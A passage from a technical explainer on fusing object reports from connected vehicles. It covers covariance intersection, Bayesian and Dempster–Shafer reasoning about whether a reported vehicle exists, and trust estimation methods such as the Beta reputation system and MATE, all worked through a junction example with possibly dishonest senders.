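where ω is between 0 and 1. For matrices, **P**⁻¹ and **R**⁻¹ take the place of 1/P and 1/R. The receiver usually picks the ω that gives the smallest total variance (the trace of the matrix) or the smallest determinant. Two copies with a variance of 1 m² each now give 1/V = ω + (1 − ω) = 1, so the variance stays at 1 m².

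The guarantee is that the true expected squared error is never larger than V, whatever the correlation. A short proof for one dimension shows why. Call the two actual errors e₁ and e₂. The error of the combined estimate is V(ωe₁/P + (1 − ω)e₂/R). The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so the squared error is at most

V²(ωe₁²/P² + (1 − ω)e₂²/R²)

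If neither input understates its error, the average of e₁² is at most P and the average of e₂² is at most R. The bracketed term then averages at most ω/P + (1 − ω)/R, which is 1/V, so the expected squared error is at most V² × 1/V = V. This bound holds for any correlation between e₁ and e₂, but it can fail if P or R is too small.

Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) state the condition formally in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*. Both inputs must be unbiased, and each claimed covariance must be at least as large as the true one. The guarantee still holds if a covariance is overstated, so a receiver can inflate a doubtful one until the condition is met with sufficient confidence.

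Covariance intersection is most useful when the inputs are accurate in different directions. Suppose the car's estimate has variances of 4 m² along the side road and 1 m² across it, while a vehicle viewing the scene from the side reports 1 m² along and 4 m² across. With ω = 0.5, the combined variance is 1.6 m² in each direction, and the total variance falls from 5 to 3.2 m². If the errors were known to be independent, inverse-variance weighting would give 0.8 m² in each direction. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes such pessimism to the method treating all the data as fully correlated, which prevents it from using any independent information in the inputs.

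Covariance intersection can increase the variance of a coordinate that the new measurement doesn't cover. In one of Leonardos and Daniilidis's examples, an estimate has a variance of 5 in each of two coordinates, and a new measurement of the first coordinate alone has a variance of 1. Covariance intersection reduces the first variance to 3 but raises the second to 6. Their alternative treats fusion as a game in which one player chooses the weights and an opponent chooses the most damaging correlation, and it gives variances of 1 and 5.

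That improvement comes with a weaker guarantee. The game method ensures only that the sum of the variances is not too low, so it can understate the error in a particular direction. In another example from the paper, it combines variances of (5, 5) and (3, 7) into (3, 5) by taking each coordinate from the better input. If the errors in those two coordinates are fully correlated, the variance along the diagonal is 7.9, but the combined estimate puts it at 4. Covariance intersection gives (3.79, 5.79) for the same inputs, and its bound holds in every direction.

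### Using the part that is independent

Usually only part of an error is shared. The car and the stranger might both use the same satellite correction service, for example, while the noise in their lidars is independent. Split covariance intersection, also by Julier and Uhlmann, divides each variance into a part that may be correlated and a part that is independent. It divides only the first part by the input's weight, giving an effective variance of

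possibly correlated part / weight + independent part

and then applies inverse-variance weighting to the effective variances.

Suppose 0.5 m² of each variance at the junction may come from a shared error. The car's 4 m² then splits into 0.5 m² that is possibly shared and 3.5 m² that is independent, and the stranger's 1 m² splits into 0.5 m² of each. The best weights are 0.125 for the car and 0.875 for the stranger, which give a combined estimate of 46.5 m. Its variance is 0.94 m², between the 0.8 m² for fully independent errors and the 1 m² that ordinary covariance intersection would give.

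Cros and colleagues extend the split method to errors with a known, nonzero correlation. Their main example is process noise, the unpredictable part of an object's motion. If the crossing vehicle brakes suddenly, every tracker that predicted it would keep going makes an error in the same direction. The split method has to treat the correlation from this shared error as unknown, while the extended method uses what is known about the correlation and so gives a tighter bound. For a common noise source, they also derive a version whose computing time grows linearly with the number of estimates rather than cubically.

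They prove that, for two estimates, no linear rule can guarantee a smaller bound from the same information, whether the receiver measures size by the trace, the determinant or any other increasing function. The result covers ordinary and split covariance intersection as special cases. Marc Reinhardt and colleagues had proved the ordinary case in 2015 for two inputs that each estimate every quantity. Trumpf and colleagues extended that proof to partial estimates, such as when one source measures only position and another only speed.

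These proofs cover two inputs at a time and show which rule is best when the variances are correct. The split method also requires dividing each error into a part shared with other senders and an independent part. An error margin like the one in ETSI's messages gives only the error's total size, so the receiver has to estimate the division. A sender that supplied the division could falsely describe its whole error as independent.

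### Hidden correlation and false claims

For a single distance, covariance intersection keeps the input with the smaller claimed variance and discards the other. This is because 1/V changes linearly from 1/R to 1/P as ω goes from 0 to 1, so the smallest V is always at one end. At the junction, the method returns the stranger's report of 46 m, with a variance of 1 m², unchanged.

A variance of 1 m² is the best possible guarantee if the correlation between the two errors is unknown, because the correlation coefficient could be 0.5. The best weighted average would then put all the weight on the stranger's estimate and have a variance of exactly 1 m².

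Using only the estimate with the lower claimed variance raises the outside report's weight from 80% to 100%. If the report's true variance is 9 m², the car's expected squared error is also 9 m², compared with 5.9 m² under inverse-variance weighting and 4 m² if the car had ignored the report. The most damaging false claim is now a variance slightly below the car's own 4 m², which gets all the weight and still allows a wide gate. A sender making that claim can shift the estimate by up to 7.3 m, compared with 3.6 m under inverse-variance weighting.

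The receiver can reduce this influence by fixing ω in advance, since the guarantee holds for any value of ω. With ω = 0.5, the combined distance is still 46.8 m, but the variance is 1.6 m². If the method still sets ω itself, a variance floor above 4 m² removes the stranger's influence, because the method then uses only the car's own estimate. In ordinary weighting, the same floor would only reduce that influence.

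At the junction, it is better to use each method where its assumption holds. The car first applies covariance intersection to the stranger's report and the roadside unit's report, which may be a copy of it. This gives 46 m with a variance of 1 m². The car then raises that variance to the floor of 4 m² and combines the result with its own estimate by inverse variance, which gives 48 m with a variance of 2 m². This second step requires the car's errors to be independent of those in the outside reports. If the car has broadcast its estimate and the other sources may have merged it into theirs, the second step also needs covariance intersection or its split version.

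## Deciding whether a reported object exists

In the second version of the junction example, the building hides the side road from the car, and only the stranger reports a vehicle there. The car has no estimate of its own, so it can neither apply the gate nor compute a weighted average. It first has to work out the probability that the vehicle exists.

### From a report to a probability

This calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the car multiplies its odds before the report by the report's likelihood ratio:

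odds after = odds before × P(report if a vehicle is there) / P(report if none is there)

Suppose a vehicle occupies that part of the side road 1% of the time, a figure the car might take from traffic counts. The odds before the report are then 1 to 99. Suppose also that an honest source reports a real vehicle there with probability 0.9 and a nonexistent one with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so the report raises the odds to 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. Even if the source is honest, the vehicle is still slightly less likely than not to be there, because the road is usually empty.

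Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the stranger lies, a figure that the car has to estimate from the source's record. In the worst case, a lying source always reports a vehicle when there is none and never reports one that is there:

P(report if a vehicle is there) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855

P(report if none is there) = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

The likelihood ratio falls to 14.4 and the probability to about 13%. Better sensors would barely change this, because lies now cause most of the false reports. Even if honest sources never raised a false alarm, the probability would be only 15%. Whether 13% justifies braking depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be.

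The result depends heavily on the starting probability. The last column below uses a likelihood ratio of 19, the maximum this one source can provide, however many reports it sends.

| Probability before the report | Source certainly honest | 5% chance of a lie | Upper limit for this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 13% | 16% |
| 10% | 91% | 61% | 68% |

The worst case may also be too pessimistic. The result depends on the chance that the source is dishonest and would lie about this particular spot. If only one dishonest source in ten would do so, the chance of a lie is 0.5% and the probability that the vehicle exists is 38%.

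*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, has a similar example in which a witness reports the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes. The witness rolls a die after each draw and tells the truth unless it shows a six. This cuts the likelihood ratio of a report from about 13 to about 4, so the listener needs two such reports to match one reliable report.

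None of these calculations uses the sender's own confidence score, which a dishonest sender can set to any value. *TruPercept* (2019) tested a dishonest score in a simulated scene where a parked truck hid a pedestrian from the receiving car. An oncoming car could see the pedestrian, but its message also contained a false object less than 10 m ahead of the receiver, with the maximum score of 1.0. Weighting by trust lowered the false object's score but did not remove the object. A separate plausibility check removed it and kept the pedestrian.

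### Why repetition has a limit

Trackers usually confirm an object by multiplying likelihood ratios from successive frames. With a ratio of 90 per frame, two reports from an untrusted source would raise the probability that the object exists from 1% to 98.8%. Hallyburton and Pajic say that this kind of scoring handles natural errors well but provides minimal security. Multiplying the ratios assumes that errors are independent across frames, but a source that lies in one frame will probably lie in the next.

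Let t be the probability that the source is honest, and consider everything it has sent about the vehicle as one piece of evidence. If the vehicle exists, the probability of this evidence is at most t, because in the worst case only an honest source would send it. If there is no vehicle, the probability is at least 1 − t, because a dishonest source would send it anyway. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed

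t / (1 − t) = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

This limit holds no matter how many times the stranger repeats the report. If the starting probability is 1%, the stranger's reports alone can never raise it above 16%. For the probability to exceed 50%, the car would have to be more than 99% sure that the stranger was honest.

If honest errors are independent between frames, the ratio is 14.4 after one report, 15.4 after two in a row and 13.9 after three. It falls at the third because an honest source with a detection rate of 0.9 would quite often have missed the vehicle at least once by then, while the model assumes that a liar never misses. Under that assumption, a single missed frame would prove the source honest. The car should instead assume that a liar also imitates an honest source's occasional misses. A missed frame is then not evidence of honesty, and the ratio approaches 19 and stays there.

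A source can also gain influence if its earlier reports are part of the evidence used to judge its later ones. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using only the other vehicles' reports to estimate whether an object exists. They tested the method on simulated scenes in which three to five vehicles, one of them an attacker, shared object lists. It flagged every attacker that invented a single object and 90% of those that hid one. When they included each source's own reports in the estimate, the same threshold flagged none of the attackers that invented an object and 6% of those that hid one. A different threshold could restore detection, but it flagged more honest vehicles than the full method did.

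### Sources that fail together

Suppose a second vehicle, also with a 5% chance of lying, reports the same vehicle on the side road. If the two sources fail independently, the car can multiply their likelihood ratios (14.4 × 14.4 is about 206), which gives a 68% probability that the reported vehicle exists. If one person controls both sources, they lie together, so the second report adds almost nothing. The middle row below assumes a 1% chance that a shared fault makes both report a phantom, with each source's total chance of a false report unchanged.

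| How the two sources are related | Likelihood ratio of both reports | Probability that the vehicle exists |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 206 | 68% |
| 1% chance of a shared fault | 59 | 37% |
| One person controls both | 15 | 13% |

Vehicles from different makers are less likely to share a fault, but they may still use the same lidar or detection software. If that software mistakes a reflection for a car, every vehicle that runs it may report the same nonexistent car. Graf warns that the assumption of independent errors "fails routinely" in collective settings.

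A small chance of a shared fault also limits how much evidence a large group of sources can provide. With a 1% chance that all the sources fail together, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the probability that the vehicle exists cannot rise above 50% however many sources agree. In the model behind the table, three agreeing sources give 39%, but five give 32%. At least one of five imperfect sources would often miss a real vehicle, so complete agreement starts to suggest a shared fault.

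Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They used error rates from experiments, in which 48% of witnesses failed to identify the culprit and about 13% would pick an innocent suspect by chance. They added a small probability that the line-up was biased, in which case 90% of witnesses would choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from a 50% probability of guilt and a 1% chance of bias, no number of unanimous witnesses could establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even with a one in 10,000 chance of bias, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

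Doubt about honesty weakens evidence much less when the evidence comes from many independent sources. Suppose one source's report would have a likelihood ratio of ten billion if the source were certainly honest. A 5% chance of a lie reduces that ratio to at most 19. Ten independent sources with a ratio of 10 each would also give a combined ratio of ten billion if all were certainly honest. With the same doubt about each source and a detection rate of 0.9, each ratio falls only to 6.3, and their product is still about 100 million. *A defense of Columbo* makes the same comparison between one strong piece of evidence and ten weak ones.

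An attacker can pose as several vehicles by using several identities. In Asavisanu and colleagues' design, each vehicle receives one permanent identity when its maker first starts the system, and a central authority knows which temporary pseudonyms belong to it. The authority can therefore tell when two pseudonyms come from one vehicle, but the car at the junction cannot, because it sees only the pseudonyms. Radio measurements may help if two supposed vehicles transmit from the same place. Neither method detects an owner who sends false reports from two real cars.

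### What silence means

A source may also receive the car's request for information, or broadcast its usual list, and mention no vehicle on the side road. This is evidence against the vehicle only if the source could have seen it. Let v be the probability that the reported spot was within its view. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, the likelihood ratio of an honest source's silence is

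(1 − 0.9v) / (1 − 0.01v)

The ratio is 1 if the source could not see the spot, and about 0.1 if it certainly could. The same formula applies to the car's own sensors. The table shows how the 13% estimate after the stranger's report changes if the car detects nothing.

| Chance that the car could see the spot | Likelihood ratio of detecting nothing | Probability that the vehicle exists |
|---|---|---|
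| 0% | 1 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 7% |
| 90% | 0.19 | 3% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.4% |

An outside source's failure to report a vehicle is weaker evidence that the vehicle is absent, because the source may be hiding it. With a 5% chance that the source is lying, the likelihood ratio of its silence is 0.15 instead of 0.10, and repeated silence cannot lower the combined ratio below 1/19. A vehicle's omission from a single message may be even weaker evidence, because ETSI's rules let a sender leave out some vehicles.

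Liu and colleagues apply the same principle. They treat a source's failure to report an object as evidence against the object's existence only if the source's message arrived and the source declared that it could see the location. Asavisanu and colleagues' vehicles likewise neither confirm nor dispute reports about places outside their own view.

### Estimating the visible area

Before a system can count a sensor's failure to detect an object as evidence that the object isn't there, it has to know which areas the sensor could observe. Hallyburton and Pajic's ray-tracing method projects the lidar's points onto the ground plane and converts each one to an angle and a distance. It then joins the farthest points at each angle into a polygon and treats the area inside as visible. Hallyburton and Pajic also tried fitting a concave hull, a boundary that can bend inwards, around all the points, but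 ray tracing did better in every test.

A fixed circle ignores obstructions, so it can heavily penalise an honest source. Suppose the source has a clear view of four vehicles, but a lorry hides six others within its 100 m range. A receiver that uses a 100 m circle would count six misses out of ten and might wrongly conclude that the source was faulty or dishonest. The circle can also lead the receiver to dismiss a real object. If the car at the junction wrongly assumed that it could see through the building, its own failure to detect the vehicle would lower the probability that the vehicle exists from 13% to 1.4%.

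An attacker can produce the same mistake by interfering with the lidar. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025) added false points to lidar data from simulated streets, real streets and an indoor robot. A false point beyond a wall makes ray tracing extend the visible area past the wall. Only 100 to 150 such points reduced the precision of ray tracing and hull fitting by 18% to 60%. Precision here is the share of the area marked visible that the sensor could see.

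They then trained a neural network to estimate the probability that each cell of a ground map is visible. When its training included attacked data, its precision under attack was nearly the same as without one. It could still miss much of the visible area in unfamiliar surroundings. A version trained on the indoor robot's attacked data kept a precision of 0.97 on attacked street data but found only 55% of the visible area. Missing visible area is the safer mistake when deciding whether an object exists, because the receiver only ignores some cases where the lack of a reported object could have been used as evidence. The network's output could also serve directly as v in the formula above.

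These methods work on lidar data, which a car that receives object lists does not have. The car relies instead on the visible area that the sender declares. A dishonest sender can falsely declare the side road empty, as in one of the attacks that Ansari and colleagues list. The car can use a map to reject some of these claims, such as when the declared view passes through a building, but the map will not show a parked lorry that blocks the sender's view.

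The sender can also claim it could not see a vehicle that it did see. Its silence then doesn't affect the car's estimate, but the car loses a warning and has no reason to distrust the sender. Liu and colleagues exclude this behaviour from their threat model because it withholds information rather than supplying false information. Their tests also assume every declared visible area is accurate. Hallyburton and Pajic expect false declarations to cause disagreements that would lower trust in the sender, but they did not test this. The good detection results in both studies are therefore little evidence of how well the methods handle senders that lie about what they can see.

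### Dempster–Shafer theory

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, and the car may have no traffic counts to estimate one from. Dempster–Shafer theory, the main alternative, lets the car leave part of its belief uncommitted. At the junction, the car divides a total mass of 1 among "vehicle", "no vehicle" and "either". If the stranger is honest with probability 0.95 and the car treats honest reports as correct, the report puts 0.95 on "vehicle" and 0.05 on "either". The belief in "vehicle" is then 0.95, and its plausibility, which also includes the uncommitted mass, is 1.

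Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other. It assigns each product to the possibilities that both masses cover, or counts it as conflict if there are none. It then discards the total conflict, k, and divides the remaining masses by 1 − k, as *Combining Uncertain and Paradoxical Evidences for DSm Hybrid Models* sets out.

Most of the gap between the belief of 0.95 and the Bayesian result of 13% comes from leaving out how rarely a vehicle is there. The car can add that information as a second source, with 0.01 on "vehicle" and 0.99 on "no vehicle". Combining the two sources gives 0.01 for "vehicle" and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for "no vehicle". Dividing 0.01 by the sum of these values gives a belief of 17% in "vehicle", close to the Bayesian result. Dempster's rule also assumes that sources are independent. If the car combined the stranger's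 report with a copy of it, the belief before adding the traffic figure would rise from 0.95 to 0.9975.

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, who imagined two doctors examining the same patient. One is confident of meningitis and the other of concussion, but both allow a small chance of a brain tumour. In a road version, one source gives 0.9 to "lorry" and 0.1 to "plastic sheet", while the other gives 0.9 to "motorcycle" and 0.1 to "plastic sheet". The plastic sheet is the only possibility they share, with a product of 0.01, and the other 0.99 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict by dividing 0.01 by 0.01, which makes the plastic sheet certain. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that the result does not depend on the numbers in examples of this kind. The sheet would be just as certain if each source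 gave it only 0.001.

Other rules treat the conflict differently. The results below follow *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, with the labels changed to the road version.

| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discarded | Plastic sheet 1 |
| Smets | Assigned to "none of these" | Plastic sheet 0.01, none of these 0.99 |
| Yager | Assigned to "any of the three" | Plastic sheet 0.01, any of the three 0.99 |
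| Dubois and Prade | Assigned to the pair of possibilities that clashed | Lorry or motorcycle 0.81, lorry or sheet 0.09, motorcycle or sheet 0.09, sheet 0.01 |

The last result is the most useful to a driver, because it keeps most of the mass on a solid vehicle of uncertain type.

Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that users should first check how much the sources conflict, or discount sources that may be unreliable. Discounting works well in this example. If each source has a 5% chance of being unreliable, the car multiplies each source's masses by 0.95 and puts the remaining 0.05 on "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives 40% each to "lorry" and "motorcycle" and 17% to "plastic sheet", with 2% left uncommitted. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that both sources may be equally reliable, and that users have no theory for judging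 beforehand when to trust the result.

Rolf Haenni replied that the example was misleading, and offered a solution in which more than one possibility could be true. *DSmT* answers that this changes the problem, because Zadeh's possibilities excluded one another. Both objections come from supporters of a rival theory. Zadeh also conjectured that some evidence cannot be combined. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) argues that the conjecture does not affect the rule if the masses represent conditional distributions.

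Bayes' rule has a similar weakness. If one source gives a lorry zero probability and another gives a motorcycle zero probability, multiplying their probabilities also leaves only the plastic sheet. With either theory, the car avoids this absurd answer by allowing for some chance that each source is wrong.

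## Estimating how far each source can be trusted

The 5% chance that the stranger lies was an assumption. To replace it with an estimate, the car needs a record of how often the stranger's reports have agreed with other evidence, and a rule for turning that record into a number between 0 and 1.

### Counting agreements and disagreements

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, devised such a rule for online marketplaces. If a source has r agreements and s disagreements on record, its trust is

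trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With seven agreements and one disagreement, trust is 8/10 = 0.8. With no record at all, it is 0.5.

This number is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is, given the record. Its parameters are α = r + 1 and β = s + 1, and its variance is αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)). After eight comparisons, the trust of 0.8 has a typical error of 0.12. A source with 79 agreements and 19 disagreements also has a trust of 0.8, but with a typical error of only 0.04.

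A source needs a long record of agreement before it can be given high trust. An unbroken run of 18 agreements gives a trust estimate of 0.95, and reaching 0.99 takes 98. The agreements also have to be independent, so successive frames of the same parked van don't count as separate agreements.

Each entry in the record can be a fraction, with larger fractions counting for more. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to high-value transactions, so that a seller cannot build a reputation on trivial sales. A car could likewise give little weight to agreement about a parked van in plain view, and more to agreement about a moving vehicle that few others could see.

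### Separating doubt from distrust

A trust of 0.5 can mean that the car knows nothing about a source, or that it knows the source is wrong half the time. Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, separates the two by dividing a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three follow directly from the record:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

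| Agreements and disagreements | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 79 and 19 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

Trust equals belief plus half the uncertainty. The stranger at the junction belongs in the top row, and a source known to be unreliable belongs in the bottom row.

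Subjective logic also discounts a second-hand opinion by the trust placed in its source. Suppose a roadside unit reports that the stranger has 18 agreements and no disagreements, which gives a belief of 0.9. The car's own record of the roadside unit is seven agreements and one disagreement, which gives a belief of 0.7. Multiplying the two gives the car a belief of 0.63 in the stranger, and the remaining 0.37 is uncertainty. Converted back into a record, the 18 agreements count as about 3.4. If the car had no record of the roadside unit, the report would have no weight.

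### Strangers, old evidence and new identities

A car may meet a source at a junction for a few seconds and never again, so the source's initial trust value often matters more than its track record. In its 2024 white paper, 5GAA recommends assuming no initial trust between vehicles and building it up from zero. But a receiver that set initial trust to exactly zero would ignore a new source's warning altogether, while a value such as 0.3 would give the warning some weight.

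The strength of the starting value also matters. Beta distributions with α = 0.6 and β = 1.4 and with α = 3 and β = 7 both have an average of 0.3, but after five agreements, trust rises to 0.8 with the first and 0.53 with the second. A weak starting value lets honest new sources gain influence quickly, but also dishonest ones that report accurately at first to build trust.

A vehicle could earn trust by reporting accurately for weeks, then send one false report. Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar case on eBay, where three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and by making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

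The basic formula adapts slowly when a source's behaviour changes, because it weights old and new evidence equally. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the Beta model assumes each participant has a fixed probability of behaving well. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The receiver multiplies the old counts by this factor whenever new evidence arrives. Suppose a source agrees 25 times and then starts to lie. Without forgetting, it takes 26 lies in a row to bring its trust below 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, it takes seven. The drawback is that, with this factor, even a perfect source's trust can't exceed 0.92, because the old counts eventually fade as fast as new ones arrive.

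Pseudonym changes are a harder problem because each one erases the sender's trust record. If every new identifier starts at 0.3, an insider whose trust has fallen to 0.05 can escape the penalty by changing its identifier, while an honest vehicle at 0.95 loses most of the trust it has earned. Jøsang and Ismail avoid the issue by assuming that nobody can change identity. A central authority that can link the pseudonyms, as in Asavisanu and colleagues' design, could carry a vehicle's record from one pseudonym to the next, but then the receiver has to rely on that authority, and the vehicle's occupants lose some privacy.

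### Evidence about the sender's software

A perception system can still judge a source that has no track record from other evidence. Besides the sender's past behaviour, 5GAA's 2024 list includes the security of the communication link and the integrity of the sender's system and sensor data.

CONNECT, an EU research project that ran from September 2022 to August 2025, built a Trust Assessment Framework. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, the framework combines subjective logic with evidence collected while the vehicles are running. Some of that evidence comes from attestation, in which protected hardware measures the software a device has loaded and signs the result. Slides on the project from the French research institute IRT SystemX describe continuous checks of the hardware, the installed software and its state during operation.

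Attestation could justify a higher starting trust value for an unfamiliar vehicle, because it reduces the chance that an insider has altered the vehicle's software to send false reports. It does not show that the sensors work, so a vehicle with genuine software would pass even if its lidar were badly calibrated or an attacker had blinded its sensors from outside. Privacy also limits what a vehicle can disclose, since a detailed description of its hardware and software could identify it despite its changing pseudonyms.

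The framework's designers decide in advance which evidence to collect for each function and how much trust the function needs. According to CORDIS, the system then compares its current trust estimate with that required level during operation. 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses the same two quantities, under the names actual and required trustworthiness levels, and applies them to an example with automatic emergency braking. The paper doesn't specify how to compute them, and it lists gaps that standards still have to fill. CONNECT has released its own framework as open-source software, according to the European mobility association CCAM.

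### Estimating trust in sources and objects together

All these records depend on knowing whether a report was right, which the car can rarely confirm. It can compare the report with those from other sources, but they may be wrong too, and the weight it gives them depends on its estimates of how far they can be trusted.

Hallyburton and Pajic handle this circularity by estimating both kinds of trust at once. Their multi-agent trust estimator, MATE, keeps one Beta distribution for each source and one for each track. A computing centre at the junction receives each source's tracks, position and field of view, and repeats the same steps every frame.

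**Starting values.** Each source and each track begins with chosen values of α and β. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest, but did not test, that a few well-trusted sources, such as roadside units, could outweigh many unknown ones. They also suggest that a wide starting distribution would limit a newcomer's influence. But in their update rules, a source's weight depends only on the average of its distribution, so a newcomer's starting average has to be low as well.

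**Drift.** Before using new evidence, MATE moves each distribution a little way back towards its starting values:

new α = (1 − ω) × old α + ω × starting α

and likewise for β, where ω sets the speed. Suppose a source starts at α = 0.6 and β = 1.4, and has reached α = 9 and β = 1, a trust of 0.9. If ω is 0.1 and no new evidence arrives, its trust falls to 0.74 after ten steps and 0.55 after twenty. Unlike a forgetting factor that acts only when evidence arrives, this makes old trust expire with time.

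No sensor measures trust, so MATE derives substitute measurements, called pseudomeasurements, by comparing object lists. Each has a value and a confidence, both between 0 and 1.

| What the source did | Evidence about the track | Evidence about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the object | Value 1, with the source's trust as confidence | Value equal to the track's trust |
| Missed an object within its field of view | Value 0, with the source's trust as confidence | Value equal to 1 minus the track's trust |
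| Missed an object outside its field of view | None | None |

Evidence about a source has a confidence of 1 minus the variance of the track's trust, so a track whose trust is well established counts slightly more than one whose trust is uncertain.

**Alternating updates.** MATE first updates the trust in each track, using the sources' trust from the previous frame, and then updates the trust in each source, using the new trust in the tracks. Each piece of evidence adds confidence × value to α and confidence × (1 − value) to β. The idea comes from Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that estimates linked quantities by updating them in turn. Gibbs sampling is proven to converge when the distributions are fixed, but trust can change whenever an attack begins, so Hallyburton and Pajic cannot prove that MATE converges. In their experiments, the estimates settled quickly.

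MATE gives contradictions more weight than agreements. When a value falls below a set threshold, MATE multiplies the amount it adds to β, so a source loses trust after fewer contradictions than the number of agreements it needed to build it.

At the junction, suppose the stranger has a trust of 0.3 (α = 0.6, β = 1.4) and reports a vehicle on the side road. Two roadside units, each with a trust of 0.9, can see the spot and report nothing. The new track starts at α = 1 and β = 1. The stranger's report adds 0.3 to α, and the two silences add 1.8 to β, so trust in the track becomes 1.3/4.1 = 0.32. The stranger then receives this value of 0.32. Because it is slightly above the stranger's existing trust, that trust rises to 0.31, even though two reliable sources contradicted the report.

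If contradictions count three times as much, the silences add 5.4 instead, and trust in both the track and the stranger falls to 0.17. The heavier weight is therefore essential when the only evidence is recent.

It does not help if only the stranger can see the side road. The stranger's report then raises trust in the track, which in turn raises trust in the stranger. Under the rules above, ignoring the drift, ten frames of an unopposed report raise trust in the track from 0.5 to 0.86 and trust in the stranger from 0.3 to 0.67, although nothing has confirmed either figure. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that a single source's reports cannot establish whether an object is real, and that MATE is ineffective where few sources overlap.

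### Scaling the update by trust

MATE flags low-trust tracks for downstream software but keeps following them as evidence about the sources. It also multiplies the Kalman gain by the source's trust raised to an adjustable power.

In the first version of the junction example, the car's sensors and the stranger both detect the crossing vehicle. With a power of 1 and a trust of 0.3, the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the combined distance becomes

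50 + 0.24 × (46 − 50) = 49.0 m

instead of 46.8 m. The effect is the same as raising the stranger's variance from 1 m² to 12.7 m². The largest shift that one accepted report can cause, even with a claimed variance near zero, falls from 5.15 m to about 1.5 m.

| True variance of the stranger's report | Full gain (0.8) | Variance floor of 4 m² | Gain scaled by trust (0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | 0.8 m² | 1.25 m² | 2.4 m² |
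| 9 m² | 5.9 m² | 3.25 m² | 2.8 m² |

The table shows the actual expected squared error of the combined estimate. Scaling the gain by trust protects the car best when the untrusted source is inaccurate, but loses most of the benefit when the source is as accurate as reported. The car must also recompute its variance for the smaller gain. Keeping the full-gain variance of 0.8 m² would make it overconfident by a factor of about three.

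Raising the adjustable power from 0.5 to 2 changes the combined distance from 48.2 m to 49.7 m, so the effect of a trust of 0.3 depends on the power chosen. Hallyburton and Pajic tried powers from 0.1 to 10 while tuning MATE.

Scaling the gain is partly meant to resist attackers who move real objects gradually out of place. But MATE matches tracks by position, and a source that shifts an object by a metre or two can still match. It then receives the same favourable evidence as an accurate source and keeps its weight. To catch such a source, the car needs a record of its position errors, like the average squared difference used earlier to estimate a source's variance.

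### How MATE performed in simulation

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at city junctions in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four sources, some vehicles and some fixed sensors. The sources recorded camera and lidar data ten times a second and ran real detection software on it, so the data included natural errors. Hallyburton and Pajic added the attacks afterwards by changing the recorded detections. To set MATE's parameters, they ran several thousand versions of it on hundreds of randomly generated attacks. They then reported three cases in detail.

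Tracking error was measured with OSPA, a score that combines errors in position with a penalty for reporting too many or too few objects. In the first case, one source reported fixed false objects, and MATE removed 94% of the resulting increase in OSPA. In the second case, two of the four sources reported false objects that wandered at random. Those two sources' own OSPA rose from about 1.2 to over 7, and MATE removed 76% of the error on average. In the third case, one source hid two real objects. The merged picture hardly changed, with or without MATE, because the other sources could see both objects. MATE still quickly lowered its trust in the attacker.

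The headline figure of 94% thus comes from one case with a single attacker. The claim that MATE detects compromised sources "with near 90% accuracy" rests on average scores of 87% for sources and 92% for tracks in the first case. An honest source's score is its trust, and a compromised source's score is 1 minus its trust. A score of 87% therefore means that trust was 0.13 away from the ideal on average, not that MATE correctly classified 87% of the sources.

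The scoring also labels a source as compromised or honest based on how well its whole object list matches the objects it could see. A source that reported 19 real vehicles and one false one would score 97% on this measure (the F1 score, which combines false and missed objects). Depending on the cutoff, the scoring could treat that attacker as honest and give MATE a better score for trusting it.

None of the three cases involved a source that moved real objects. There were also few sources, and all of them watched the same junction.

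### How true reports hide a false one

An attacker needs to report only one phantom vehicle to stop a car. Suppose a source reports 19 real vehicles and one phantom in each of ten frames, and the car can check every report.

| What the car counts | Agreements | Disagreements | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the source's reports together | 190 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Reports of the false vehicle only | 0 | 10 | 0.08 |

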